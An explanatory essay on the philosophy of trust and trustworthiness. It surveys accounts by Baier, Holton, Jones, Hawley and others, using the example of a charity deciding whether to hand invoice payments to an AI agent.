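# Who or what is trustworthy, how we can know it, and what should guide reliance

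## Three questions about trust

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on, and trustworthiness is the property they hope those others have. Moral philosophers wrote little about either before the 1980s. Since then a large literature has developed on what trust is, when it is reasonable and what good it does, and some of it now deals with machines and organisations as well as people. Much of it addresses three questions, all of which can arise in a routine practical decision.

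A small charity receives a few dozen invoices a month, from its landlord, a printer, a van-hire firm and so on. Its treasurer spends about two days a month checking and paying them. A company offers to sell the charity an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with some discretion over how. The agent would read each invoice, compare it with the charity's orders, and then pay it from the charity's bank account, hold it, or send the supplier a query. Money that goes to the wrong account may never come back. So the treasurer has to ask:

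1. What would make this agent, or the company behind it, trustworthy? Is software even the sort of thing that can be trustworthy, or can it only work well or badly? This is the metaphysical question.
2. How could she know? She has a sales demonstration, a free trial month and the word of a friend at another charity. This is the epistemological question.
3. Should the charity hand over the account, and if so for which payments, up to what sum and with what checks? This is the normative question.

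### Reliance, trust and betrayal

Reliance is broader than trust. The philosopher Richard Holton defines it as planning on something happening, or acting on the supposition that it will, and many writers on trust follow him. As Carolyn McLeod points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, this means that one can rely on something while doubting it. A hiker who crosses a rope bridge, afraid that it may not hold, is still relying on it. A bridge, a bookkeeper or a bank is reliable if it performs as expected.

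Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further factor. McLeod gives three conditions: the truster accepts being vulnerable to the trustee (whoever is trusted), relies on the trustee's competence, and relies on the trustee's willingness. Philosophers disagree about what the further factor is, and candidates include goodwill and commitment. They agree more about how to tell that it is present, and the usual test comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay that did most to start the modern debate.

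Baier's example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have wronged them. Trust is different: "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." In another of her examples, shoppers still have to buy food after a poisoning scare. They no longer trust other people not to poison it, but they may rely on those people's fear of the new security guards. They may also combine reliance with trust, relying on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and, up to a point, trusting him to want his customers unharmed.

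Suppose the charity employs a human bookkeeper. If she pays an invoice twice because she is tired, the treasurer is disappointed, but if she pays her brother-in-law for work he never did, she has betrayed the charity. The treasurer may well be furious when the AI agent pays a forged invoice, but it is unclear whether fury at the agent makes any more sense than fury at a broken lock. Fury at the company seems easier to defend if it promised that its product would catch forgeries.

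People blur all this in ordinary English when they say they trust the car to start or the ice to hold. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of the word, meaning reliance together with a belief that things will turn out well. In his example of trusting a person this way, someone arrives at work without keys and trusts a colleague to be there because the colleague always comes in early. If the colleague is late that day, they haven't betrayed anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes his contrast with affective trust, in which the truster also thinks the trustee ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. A company that advertises "AI you can trust" may be claiming only the predictive kind.

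Betrayal works better as a test for ordinary cases than as a definition. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse the favour, hoping that this will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If he dents the car, the parents can hardly claim that he betrayed them, since they half expected it.

### Trust to do what?

People rarely trust anyone without limit. Trust is usually a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X. You might trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after your daughter. The treasurer might trust the agent to pay the landlord the same sum every month but not to judge whether a new supplier exists. The question "Is the agent trustworthy?" is too vague to answer until we specify X. We also need to specify B, because "the agent" could mean the model, the software around it or the company behind the product.

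Baier prefers the variant "A trusts B with valued thing C" because it brings out the trustee's discretion. Someone who looks after a thing for another person has some say in how to do it, within limits that nobody spells out in full. Her example of a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, considers the opposite problem, in which the trustee has to decide something the instructions don't cover. You agree to mind your friends' baby for two hours, but they don't return on time and you have a train to catch for an important meeting. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour you know slightly, or take her to London, and your friends never said which you should do. An invoice agent can face a similar choice. The rent is due today, and an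 email has just arrived, apparently from the landlord, giving new bank details. The charity's rules require the agent to pay the rent on time and to pay only known accounts, but they don't specify which rule gives way if the old account has closed, so in handing over the job the charity has also handed over that judgement.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two arguments against treating the three-place form as basic. Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind, so plain "A trusts B" must be the basic form. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton add that nobody analyses love as "Antony loves Cleopatra for her something-or-other", and that trust may be like love in this way. Katherine Hawley, by contrast, can derive the plain form from the three-place one by treating trust in someone as relying on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. The dispute matters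 for infants and old friends, but much less for a charity that is buying a service for one job.

Trustworthiness has a thin and a thick sense. In the thin sense, which McLeod uses through most of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone is trustworthy for me just in case I can trust them. In the thick sense, trustworthiness is a virtue, a settled part of a person's character that shows in dealings with everyone. A getaway driver may be trustworthy in the thin sense for the rest of the gang without having the virtue. (Baier makes a related point early in her essay, that conspiracy thrives on trust as much as fellowship does.) Thin trustworthiness is enough for handling the invoices, but the thick kind matters when the job changes. If honesty is part of a bookkeeper's character, the treasurer has some reason to expect honesty in her next role, whereas a good record at paying the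 rent, taken alone, gives much less reason to expect this.

On the majority view, distrust is more than the absence of trust. Before the treasurer had heard of the company, she neither trusted nor distrusted it. One can also decline to rely on someone without distrusting them. McLeod's example is a colleague whom one does not ask for help because she is terribly busy. The colleague has no complaint, but she would have one if she learned that people had suspected her for no good reason. Hawley therefore defines distrust as not relying on someone to do something while believing that they have a commitment to do it. Jason D'Cruz offers the counterexample of a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to do so, but he is placing a bet, and it seems wrong to say that he distrusts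 them. The exact definition is still in dispute.

### Four cases

McLeod calls trust well-grounded if the trustee is in fact trustworthy, and justified if it is rational, for instance because the truster has good evidence. This distinction helps us see that answering one of the treasurer's questions does not answer the other two.

Suppose first that two companies offer invoice agents. Both agents give a smooth demonstration and complete the trial month without an error. One would hold a skilfully forged invoice and the other would pay it, but no such invoice arrives during the trial. Say that the agent that would hold it is trustworthy for this job. Then one agent is in fact trustworthy, but neither the treasurer nor anyone else at the charity can tell which, and perhaps nobody at either company can.

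The bookkeeper with excellent references and twenty years of clean audits is the reverse. She has been stealing small sums all along, by a method that the audits could not catch. A treasurer who trusts her has made no mistake in reasoning. His trust is justified without being well-grounded. (A treasurer who hires an honest bookkeeper because he likes her handwriting has well-grounded trust that is not justified.)

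Sometimes it is sensible to rely on someone untrustworthy. The charity needs a payments firm for a weekend appeal, and the only one available has a history of taking extra fees without permission. The treasurer uses it, but with a prepaid balance of £200, a daily statement and a colleague who approves each transfer. As Baier puts it, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Safeguards do not prove that trust is missing, though. A parent who takes out extra insurance before lending a teenager the car may still trust him, while one who secretly follows him home probably does not.

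Last, the charity might turn down someone it knows to be trustworthy. A skilled and honest accountant might offer to take over the invoices, but her fee might be more than the treasurer's two days are worth, or a donor might require two of the charity's own staff to approve every payment. Saying no is sensible in either case and involves no distrust.

The three questions are still connected. Evidence that someone is trustworthy is usually among the best reasons for relying on them. Deciding to rely on someone can also make them more trustworthy. Victoria McGeer argues that a truster's hope can have a "galvanizing effect" on how trustees see themselves, so that the teenager becomes more responsible because his parents lent him the car. But this requires a trustee who notices that somebody is counting on him and cares about it, so a skater's faith cannot make ice thicker. And the parents still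 have three different things to consider: what being responsible with a car amounts to, whether they have grounds to expect it of their son, and whether the experiment is worth the risk of damage to the car.

### How philosophers divide the subject

The three-way division has no single author. McLeod separates the nature of trust and trustworthiness, the epistemology of trust and the value of trust, and adds a section on whether people can trust at will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the subject into nature, normativity and value. Another division has conceptual, metaphysical, epistemic and normative parts, but its metaphysical question is whether the truster's state of mind is a belief, an emotion or a disposition, while the metaphysical question in the treasurer's list is about the trustee.

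The treasurer's list also differs from McLeod in where it places the question "ought I to trust or not?" She makes it the central question of the epistemology of trust, and interprets it as whether trusting is reasonable given how things seem to the truster. That heading therefore covers two different kinds of reason. In one case discussed under it, an emergency room patient trusts the doctors because trusting them keeps her calm. Staying calm benefits her, but it is not evidence that the doctors are any good. If we separate "what do I have grounds to believe?" from "what should I do?", the benefit is relevant to the second question, while the answer to the first depends on the evidence. In 1986 Baier asked a broader question than either, "Whom should I trust in what way, and why?", and complained that moral philosophy had never made it a central question.

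### Can anyone decide to trust?

A complaint in John Wentworth's *On Trust*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, shows what goes wrong when the questions are merged. Wentworth writes that the sentence "I decided to trust her" makes no sense to him as it stands. In his view, beliefs come from prior expectations and evidence, and if there seems to be anything left to decide, something has probably gone wrong, except in the odd case of a self-fulfilling prophecy. He finds "Trust me" equally strange, since a request is not evidence. When a friend tells him that some drug prevents cancer, he asks what process led her to make the claim, and his response follows from the answer without any decision to trust her. If she half-remembers a news story, he ignores the claim. If she checks the statistics in papers for fun, he takes it seriously.

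His best guess is that other people use "trust" to mean a sort of contract. Alice promises to tell the truth, you promise to believe her, and if she turns out to be wrong you punish her somehow, which gives her a reason to be careful. He doubts that many such contracts are worth having. Most people cannot guarantee that what they say is accurate, however hard they try, they seldom realise that they have agreed to a penalty, and someone who later discovers her own error has a motive to hide it.

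Several replies to the post give simpler accounts of trust. One commenter uses the term as security engineers do, where a "trusted" component is one that can break the system's guarantees. Deciding to trust Alice then means deciding to let her guard the cookie jar alone, which a person can certainly do. Another defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. You may be 95% sure that someone is on your side and still have to choose between a plan that works if they are and one that protects you if they aren't.

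The treasurer's second and third questions separate two things that Wentworth finds mixed together. Her estimate of how likely the agent is to pay the right people should depend on the evidence, and, as Wentworth says, she isn't free to choose it. But she can choose whether to give the agent access to the account. A 95% chance that it handles an invoice correctly might be high enough for a £40 stationery bill and far too low for a £40,000 payment to a builder, even though her estimate is the same in both cases.

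Some philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in nearly the same way. Berislav Marušić, in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* (2017), observes that people rely on others because it is worthwhile to do so, but don't trust them for that reason. He concludes that reliance is a matter of action, and that trust is a belief held while regarding the other as a person who answers for what they do. Trust can then be the reason for relying on someone. Kelsall, in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024), goes further and denies that trust is a form of reliance. On that account, trust is a belief about what would happen if one were to rely on someone. This fits the fact that the treasurer can trust another charity's bookkeeper whom she will never employ.

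Other philosophers doubt that trust can be defined so neatly. Holton gives the example of trusting a friend to be sincere without believing that he will be. If that is possible, trust is not simply a belief. Baier argues in *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures, that trust exposes a flaw in sorting mental states into thinking, feeling and willing, because if it is any of these it is all three. It includes a belief in the other's goodwill and competence, and it has its own feel, which people notice when they walk from a friendly neighbourhood into a tense one. She may be right that the ordinary word covers all three, in which case Wentworth has described trust correctly and merely dislikes it. But she did not think that people can trust on request. In a passage that McLeod quotes, she calls "Trust me!" an invitation that most of us "cannot accept at will".

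The complaint applies most strongly to trust in what people say, the source of nearly all of Wentworth's examples. Someone who hears "this drug works, trust me" is under pressure to believe the claim, but she can't believe it just by deciding to. She can still decide to stop checking, perhaps because checking takes a lot of work and the speaker has been right before. The charity's treasurer is in much the same position when the salesman tells her to trust the product. He may be asking her to believe that it works, in which case he will have to show her evidence. He may also be asking for access to the bank account, which she can grant or refuse whatever she believes.

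## What makes someone trustworthy

What makes a product trustworthy is easier to work out by starting with a person. Suppose a bookkeeper applies to look after the charity's account. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject agrees that, to be trustworthy, she must be competent at the work and willing to do it. Competence can include moral skill, since someone who cannot tell discretion from concealment will not make an honest bookkeeper, however good her arithmetic. She might be willing to pay the right people because she likes the treasurer, wants a reference, fears prison, or said she would. Any of these motives could make her reliable, but philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, make her trustworthy.

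Most philosophers who defined trust gave no separate account of trustworthiness. The philosopher Karen Jones tries to correct this in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an early draft of an article that appeared in 2012. She argues that trust is the fitting response to trustworthy people, much as fear is the fitting response to danger, so an account of one has to match an account of the other. If trusting a charity's bookkeeper means believing that she wishes the charity well, then she has to do more than turn up and pay the bills to be trustworthy. If trusting her only means predicting that the bills will get paid, it would be odd to require integrity as well. A definition of trust therefore commits whoever holds it to a view of trustworthiness, even if they never stated one.

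### Likelihood and self-interest

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gives the least demanding answer. On his definition, when we call someone trustworthy, we mean that the probability that they will do something that benefits us, or at least does us no harm, "is high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation." We estimate this probability before we can check what they do, and we may never be able to check. Their motives are irrelevant. Philosophers call views of this kind risk assessment.

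There are good reasons to see trust as risk assessment. If two bookkeepers are each 99% likely to handle the charity's money correctly, the money is equally safe with either of them, whatever their motives. The view also covers trust between people who can't stand each other. Thomas W. Simpson (2023), in *Trust: A Philosophical Study*, imagines a group of oligarchs who have no affection for each other but agree to raise their prices in stages. Whoever goes first has to trust the others to follow instead of undercutting her, and she goes first because she has good reason to expect them to follow.

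Jones objects that this sense of "trustworthy" is too broad to be useful. Fear, habit, vanity and virtue can all make a person likely to do something, so the people Gambetta would call trustworthy may have nothing else in common. Nobody could build a theory of how to make people more trustworthy in this sense, or say why we should want to. This sense of the word also leaves out the truster, since it relates only a person and an action. Jones does grant that the matching idea of trust, as an estimate of probability, can help explain why people cooperate.

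The philosopher Lawrence Becker raised a related worry that accounts like Gambetta's either equate trust with careful calculation or leave no room for it. The economist Oliver Williamson is happy with the second result. He would keep the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers, and treat other dealings as calculation. Simpson remarks that many people will take this as a refutation of the view that led to it.

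The treasurer has to consider a bookkeeper's motives even if, as a defender of risk assessment can still argue, a probability is all she needs to decide whom to hire. A probability holds only under the conditions that produced it. A bookkeeper who is honest because she fears the auditors may be 99% likely to pay correctly this year, but much less likely to do so if the charity stops having audits. Her motives are therefore evidence of how long the probability will hold.

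The political theorist Russell Hardin defines a person as trustworthy towards you in some matter if it is in her own interest to act in yours, usually because she wants to keep up the relationship. He says her interest "encapsulates" yours, but this need only cover the interests you are counting on her to serve. The definition suits many business dealings, in which people know little about each other's motives beyond where their interests lie. It also explains why a supplier who hopes for years of business seems safer to rely on than one who is about to retire.

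McLeod's counterexample to Hardin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. His interest in maintaining the relationships leads him to look after enough of the women's interests to make them stay. They also have an interest in his not seeing them as objects, but he can ignore it because they don't know about the daydreams. He appears to be trustworthy on Hardin's definition, but the women would deny that he is if they knew why he employed them. McLeod concludes that Hardin has described reliability rather than trustworthiness.

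Hardin can reply that trustworthiness is always limited in scope. The women count on their employer for fair pay and decent treatment, and he is trustworthy in those matters because he provides both. Whether this reply is convincing depends on what else the women were counting on. Few people list "does not secretly regard me as an object" among their expectations of an employer, but most would say they had been counting on it if they found out that their employer saw them that way.

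Jones attacks the motive with an example that Hardin took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and a merchant named Trifonov make money together out of army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Jones thinks the officer's expectations never mattered to Trifonov in themselves, and that he met them only while doing so was profitable. Hardin can still say that Trifonov was trustworthy until the posting ended, but it seems more natural to say that the officer then discovered Trifonov had never been trustworthy.

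### Goodwill

Baier's account would exclude both Trifonov and the employer. On her view, a trustworthy person acts out of goodwill towards the truster, or towards whatever the truster has entrusted to them. Relying on someone's fear or anger is not trust, and neither is relying on "motives not directed on one at all". Goodwill in Baier's sense includes knowing how to show it. In one of her examples, someone who sincerely hopes to teach you to be more careful breaches your trust by creeping up on you in the library stacks and seizing you from behind.

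This account can explain why people feel betrayed. If the treasurer was relying on the bookkeeper to care about the charity, and the bookkeeper steals from it, the charity loses money and the treasurer also learns something about how the bookkeeper regarded it. If a lock fails, she learns only that it was weak.

But we seem able to trust people without expecting goodwill from them, as we do with strangers. The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor to use proper professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds him irritating. Hawley adds that if trusting someone involves expecting goodwill, distrusting them should involve expecting ill will. Yet one can distrust a bookkeeper because she is careless, without supposing that she means harm.

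Goodwill may not be enough, either. Holton's example is a confidence trickster who relies on your goodwill to get your money but doesn't trust you. Zac Cogley replies that trust involves believing that the other person *owes* us goodwill, which the trickster does not believe about his victim.

The trickster case shows that Baier's definition of trust needs repair, but it leaves open whether goodwill is enough to make someone trustworthy. McLeod takes the case to show that the victim is not trustworthy for the trickster, because he isn't trusting her. But in the thin sense, someone is trustworthy for me if I *can* trust them, and the trickster could trust his victim, even though he doesn't, because she is kind and would probably keep her word to him.

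Two other examples concern the trustee more directly. In the first, a colleague you like may assume that you will cover for him whenever he is late. You wish him well but object to his counting on you. In her earlier goodwill account from 1996, Jones therefore added the condition that the truster expects the other person to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. In the second, someone is reliably benevolent but does not share your values. A bookkeeper might be devoted to the charity and see nothing wrong with backdating a receipt to help it win a grant. McLeod and several others respond by making shared values, norms or interests part of what the truster expects.

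Jones later abandoned the goodwill account, including her own version. If goodwill means friendly feeling, O'Neill's example of the irritated doctor refutes the account. If it also covers benevolence, honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes what Jones calls a "meaningless catchall", which means only that some positive motive is present, and that motive may not even be directed at the truster. Baier could instead require that the trustworthy person's motive be incompatible with ill will. Jones answers that on some readings ill will is compatible with being trustworthy, since on a bad enough morning she snarls at everyone and still comes through for some of the people counting on her.

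### Trustworthiness as a virtue

Perhaps the motive matters less than the character behind it. Nancy Nyquist Potter defines a trustworthy person as someone whose character allows others to count on her to look after what they entrust to her. Following Aristotle, Potter requires that this care be neither excessive nor deficient. She calls this thick sense of trustworthiness "full" and the thin sense "specific".

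For Potter, full trustworthiness is a disposition to respond to trust appropriately, given who the other person is to you and what justice, compassion and the other virtues require. It cannot be a disposition to do whatever people trust you to do, because someone might trust you to hide a murder, or a mere acquaintance might trust you to be a close friend. Potter's account has the advantage of explaining why some people are so dependable, such as a bookkeeper who stays honest after the audits stop because honesty is part of her character.

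Jones argues that trustworthiness is not a virtue. Her example is a spy who has infiltrated the command of a genocidal army. The army is counting on her to help it, and the resistance is counting on her to help stop it, so trustworthiness towards the resistance requires her to be untrustworthy towards the army. Jones argues that nothing could require this of her if untrustworthiness were a vice. It makes no sense, for example, to say that honesty requires someone to lie, though justice can. Others who deny that trustworthiness is a virtue usually point out that it can serve bad ends, and that it is sometimes right to win people's trust and then break it. Jones thinks these objections prove too little, since courage can also serve bad ends and an honest person may have to lie, yet courage and honesty are recognised virtues.

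McLeod suggests two replies on Potter's behalf. The spy might disappoint the army's trust without being untrustworthy, or she might be untrustworthy in the specific sense but not in the full one. The first reply fits Potter's definition, on which the right response to trust depends on justice, and no just person would serve that army. Jones would say that this reply changes the subject. She contrasts trustworthiness with loyalty, which she understands as keeping faith with a commitment. A person who gives up a commitment can no longer be disloyal to it, but the spy cannot end the army's expectations by changing her mind, because they belong to other people. The conflict is real if trustworthiness consists in responding to those expectations, but there may be no conflict if it consists in responding to them *well*, as Potter thinks, and the spy case doesn't settle which view is right.

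Jones also notes that a person who can't do accounts is not trustworthy with them, but this is not a moral failing, whereas someone who can't tell honesty from rudeness has not fully acquired the virtue of honesty. Potter might answer that a fully trustworthy person would admit she can't do accounts, and Jones allows that this might be enough.

On other accounts, trustworthiness requires less than a whole virtue. In earlier work, McLeod identified the motive as moral integrity. On this view, you can trust a stranger to behave decently if you presume that she is committed to common decency, without supposing that she likes you. Philip Nickel holds that the truster ascribes an obligation to the trustee. Critics worry that such accounts bring in too much morality, since oligarchs who fix prices seem able to trust each other without supposing that any of them is decent.

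### Holding someone responsible

On Holton's own account, which doesn't specify a motive, to trust someone is to rely on her while taking the "participant stance" towards her, an idea he gets from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. This means treating her as responsible for what she does, and being ready to feel grateful if she comes through and betrayed if she doesn't. In a game from drama classes, you close your eyes and fall backwards, relying on the others to catch you. If they step aside, you will resent it in a way that would make no sense if a chair had given way.

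Holton defines trust, not trustworthiness, so we have to infer what makes someone trustworthy. She must at least be someone it makes sense to hold responsible, and she must do what the truster relies on her to do. Strangers and irritated doctors can meet these conditions, but chairs and cars cannot.

Critics reply that responsibility is not enough. Jones and Nickel observe that betrayal is the wrong thing to feel when someone fails by accident, and that taking the participant stance doesn't explain why. In Hawley's counterexample, her partner comes to rely on her making dinner every night. He regards her as a responsible person, but he needn't trust her to make dinner or feel betrayed if one evening she doesn't. He may know that she would hate it to become a matter of trust between them.

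Simpson adds the contrasting case of a two-year-old looking forward to her breakfast. She trusts her father because he loves her, although she lacks the concepts needed to hold him responsible for anything.

Margaret Urban Walker's extension of Holton's account helps with some of these problems. She says that we hold people responsible by expecting them to act as they *should*, which is different from predicting that they will. This handles the dinner case, since nobody thinks that Hawley ought to cook every night. Walker also allows that trustworthy people may act from goodwill, from "pride in one's role", or even from "fear of penalties for poor performance". The bookkeeper who fears the auditors can therefore be trustworthy, provided that she does what she should.

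Hawley complains that accounts like Walker's tend not to say when expectations about what a trustee should do are appropriate. The treasurer might expect the bookkeeper to work unpaid at weekends and feel let down when she refuses, but we want to be able to say that this was never a matter of trust. Jones thinks the expectation comes from someone counting on the trustee, while Hawley thinks it comes from the trustee's commitments.

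### Responding to dependence

Jones (2012) defines B as trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would take the fact that A was counting on her "to be a compelling reason for acting as counted on". Alfano and Huijts build their own account on this definition in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*.

Each part of the definition needs some explanation, which Jones supplies in the draft:

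- You count on something when your plans include an expectation that will leave you worse off if it proves false. People can count on rivers and trains as well as on each other.
- A compelling reason is one that other reasons do not easily outweigh. It need not override everything. If the bookkeeper misses the rent because her child is in hospital, she has an excuse and may still be trustworthy.
- Trustworthiness is a disposition. The bookkeeper could have it even if nobody ever gave her an account to look after.
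- She has to be able to notice when people are counting on her, and roughly for what. Someone who notices too little drops the ball. Someone who sees dependence everywhere becomes a meddler, and that also makes her untrustworthy.

The argument for this definition is that it accounts for the many motives philosophers have proposed. Jones calls motives such as friendship and conscientiousness background conditions. They explain why a person treats "he's counting on me" as a reason, just as compassion explains why someone treats "he needs my help" as a reason. Trustworthy people can therefore all treat being counted on as a reason, even if their motives differ. Similarly, members of a college admissions committee might agree to give weight to an applicant's family ties, one because it brings in donations and another because she thinks the college owes it to former students.

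Jones uses a test to show that fear fails as a background condition. Suppose I do what you expect because I am afraid of you. If I learn that there is no chance of punishment this time, your counting on me no longer moves me, even though I am still afraid of you in general. I was attending to the punishment. Trifonov fails the same test, with profit in place of punishment. The sexist employer very likely fails it too, since the women's dependence on him would stop mattering to him once they ceased to feature in his daydreams. The irritated doctor passes if he is conscientious. The trickster's victim also passes, since she would probably take it seriously if someone really were counting on her.

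Jones's second argument concerns why we have the concept of trustworthiness. Unlike a river, a dog can anticipate what we will do. People can also take into account that someone else's plans depend on them, and they can rely on each other to do so. A word for people who respond well to this dependence is useful because it helps us produce more of them, for instance when we tell a child that the others are waiting for her. Jones also thinks her account gives grounds for guarded optimism about life in large cities. Trustworthiness would be scarce among strangers if it required goodwill, long relationships or shared values, but on her account it is often enough that a stranger can see you are counting on him.

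Jones's followers accept more motives than her test seems to allow. Alfano and Huijts say that concern for reputation and solidarity with a group, as well as goodwill, can make people respond to others' dependence. Concern for reputation works best where gossip travels quickly, so that anyone who lets a neighbour down loses the benefits of later cooperation. But if a person stops caring that someone is counting on him when the neighbours will never hear of it, he looks more like Trifonov than like a good friend. Jones herself says that a love of esteem ties people only loosely to what others are counting on them to do. Solidarity seems to work better, because it includes caring about the other person's interests.

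Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold a related view, on which the truster expects the "manifest fact" of her reliance to weigh with the other person as a reason, so she has to make that reliance clear to him. Baier thought that people constantly trust others who don't know they are being trusted. If she was right, McGeer and Pettit have left out much of what we call trust. This objection has less force against Jones's definition, which concerns what the trustee *would* do if someone counted on her. Jones applies it to Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by him. She suggests that he was probably trustworthy about the time, because an obliging man would have cared that they depended on him if he had known. His regular habits did not yet show this trustworthiness, because he didn't know that his neighbours relied on them.

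The dinner case is harder for Jones. Hawley's partner is counting on her to cook dinner, and she can see that. If she doesn't treat his reliance as a compelling reason to cook, she is not trustworthy about dinner on Jones's definition. Jones can accept this result, because nobody is trustworthy in every domain, and declining trust you never invited need not be a fault, though it is decent to warn the other person not to count on you. But a babysitter who fails to turn up has wronged the parents, while a tired partner who orders pizza has wronged nobody, even though someone was counting on each of them. Jones's account describes what a good trustee is like, but it does not explain why some people owe us this response and others don't.

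### Commitments and obligations

Hawley's account is designed to explain that. To be trustworthy in some respect, she writes, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive." Commitments, as she understands them, can be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, welcome or unwelcome, and a person may acquire them by making a promise or simply by occupying a role. The babysitter has a commitment to turn up, but the partner has no commitment to cook.

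The difference between relying on someone and trusting them can be slight. Hawley describes a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, so she eats his leftovers. She relies on him, but she has no complaint if he brings less one day. Now suppose they enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley thinks that if this amounts to a commitment, she can reasonably feel betrayed when she goes hungry.

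The commitment needn't be to the truster, and the trustee needn't know that anyone trusts her. If your daughter's friend has promised to drive her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do it, although she promised you nothing and may not know that you are relying on her. Hawley can also explain why we may distrust a careless bookkeeper. She has a commitment to keep the accounts straight, and we doubt that she will meet it.

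In her later book, Hawley presents the same idea as a general definition: "to be trustworthy is to live up to one's commitments" (quoted in Metapsychology's review, *How To Be Trustworthy*). Motive is irrelevant on this definition, so the sexist employer is a problem again. He pays on time and keeps to his contracts, so he would count as trustworthy. Hawley could reply that an employer's role carries an implicit commitment to regard his staff as colleagues, and that he breaks it every day. That seems fair, but it would make the account depend on how he thinks of his staff.

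McLeod raises a different doubt about Hawley's definition. If a commitment is implicit or unwelcome, we can know about it and still have little idea what the person will do, so knowing about it may not help us decide whether to trust her. That is true, but a definition may not need to help with that decision. Hawley is saying what trustworthiness is, and we can know what it is to live up to a commitment without knowing who will.

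Andrew Kirton gives a more troublesome counterexample, about a navy veteran whose ship sank. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while he and the other enlisted men struggled in the water. The naval rescuers had a commitment to save officers first. He trusted them to ignore it, but they kept to it, and he nearly drowned. He felt betrayed. If he was right to feel betrayed, then people can betray someone's trust by keeping a commitment they were trusted to break.

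Hawley's supporters can reply that the rescuers had more than one commitment. Sailors who come upon a sinking ship are surely committed to helping whoever is in most danger, and her definition allows for commitments that arise from circumstances. The rescuers would then have kept a lesser commitment at the expense of a greater one. This reply is plausible in this case, but if we infer a commitment wherever someone reasonably feels betrayed, commitments can no longer explain why the feeling is reasonable. We need some independent way of telling what people have committed themselves to, and during the rescue the only guide was the rules, which favoured the officers.

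Jones's account describes the shipwreck more simply. The enlisted men in the water and the officers in the boats were counting on the same rescuers, who treated the officers' dependence as compelling and the enlisted men's as something that could wait. The rescuers were trustworthy to the officers but, as the veteran found out, not to him. Hawley cannot easily explain why the veteran felt betrayed, though Jones cannot easily explain why the partner may order pizza.

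Another question is how steadily someone must keep her commitments to be trustworthy. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, describes a police inspector who relies on a museum curator to help him catch an art thief. The curator has always been trustworthy before, but this time the thief is his lover, and he flips a coin to decide whether to betray the inspector. The coin favours the inspector, and the curator helps him. Carter uses the story to show that trust can succeed by luck. It also shows that keeping a commitment on one occasion is a poor measure of trustworthiness, since nobody who had seen the coin flip would rely on the curator again.

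It seems better, then, to look at what a person is disposed to do. Kelp and Simion (2023), in *What is trustworthiness?*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They apply this both to the claim that Ann is trustworthy and to the narrower claim that she is trustworthy about keeping your secrets. They also offer an account of how the two are related and how trustworthiness comes in degrees. The curator who flips a coin would lack the disposition, at least where his lover is concerned. The definition requires no particular motive. The account is simple enough that Kelp and Simion have also extended it to AI systems, based on the systems' functions.

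Obligations and commitments often coincide, but the oligarchs seem to have a commitment without an obligation. Each has undertaken to raise her prices, but it is doubtful that any of them has an obligation to carry out an illegal bargain against the public. On Hawley's definition, an oligarch who keeps her word to the others is trustworthy in that respect, but on Kelp and Simion's she is not, unless even a disreputable bargain creates obligations. The shipwreck favors Kelp and Simion's definition. The rescuers may have had an obligation to save the drowning men whatever they or the navy had undertaken, so Kelp and Simion don't need to find a hidden commitment. They do need to say which obligation takes priority when military orders conflict with ordinary humanity, because the veteran's complaint depends on it.

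### Several kinds of trustworthiness

So many counterexamples might suggest that the search was misconceived. Simpson draws this conclusion about trust. He thinks trust takes several forms, and that no single attitude is *the* attitude of trust.

Simpson argues partly by induction from failed definitions. One defines trust as a belief that someone will come through, but a shopkeeper who puts a convicted thief on the till because she thinks everyone deserves a second chance may have no settled view about whether he will steal. Another requires warm feeling, which the oligarchs lack. A third requires holding people responsible, which the two-year-old can't do. Simpson reports that he could find a counterexample just as easily for every other definition he came across.

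He also looks at how people use the word "trust". We trust a friend with our pet tortoise, trust Jenny as an electrician, and trust that the fog will clear. A patrol trusts its scout by walking where he walks, and neighbours live together in trust. Some of these describe attitudes, one describes an action, and the last describes a relationship between people, so no single definition is likely to fit them all.

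The word's uses resemble each other, so he doesn't think it is merely ambiguous, like "bank". He proposes that the uses grew from one root, reliance on other people's free cooperation. This root explains why threats, deception and manipulation seem opposed to trust, since the people we threaten or deceive do not cooperate freely.

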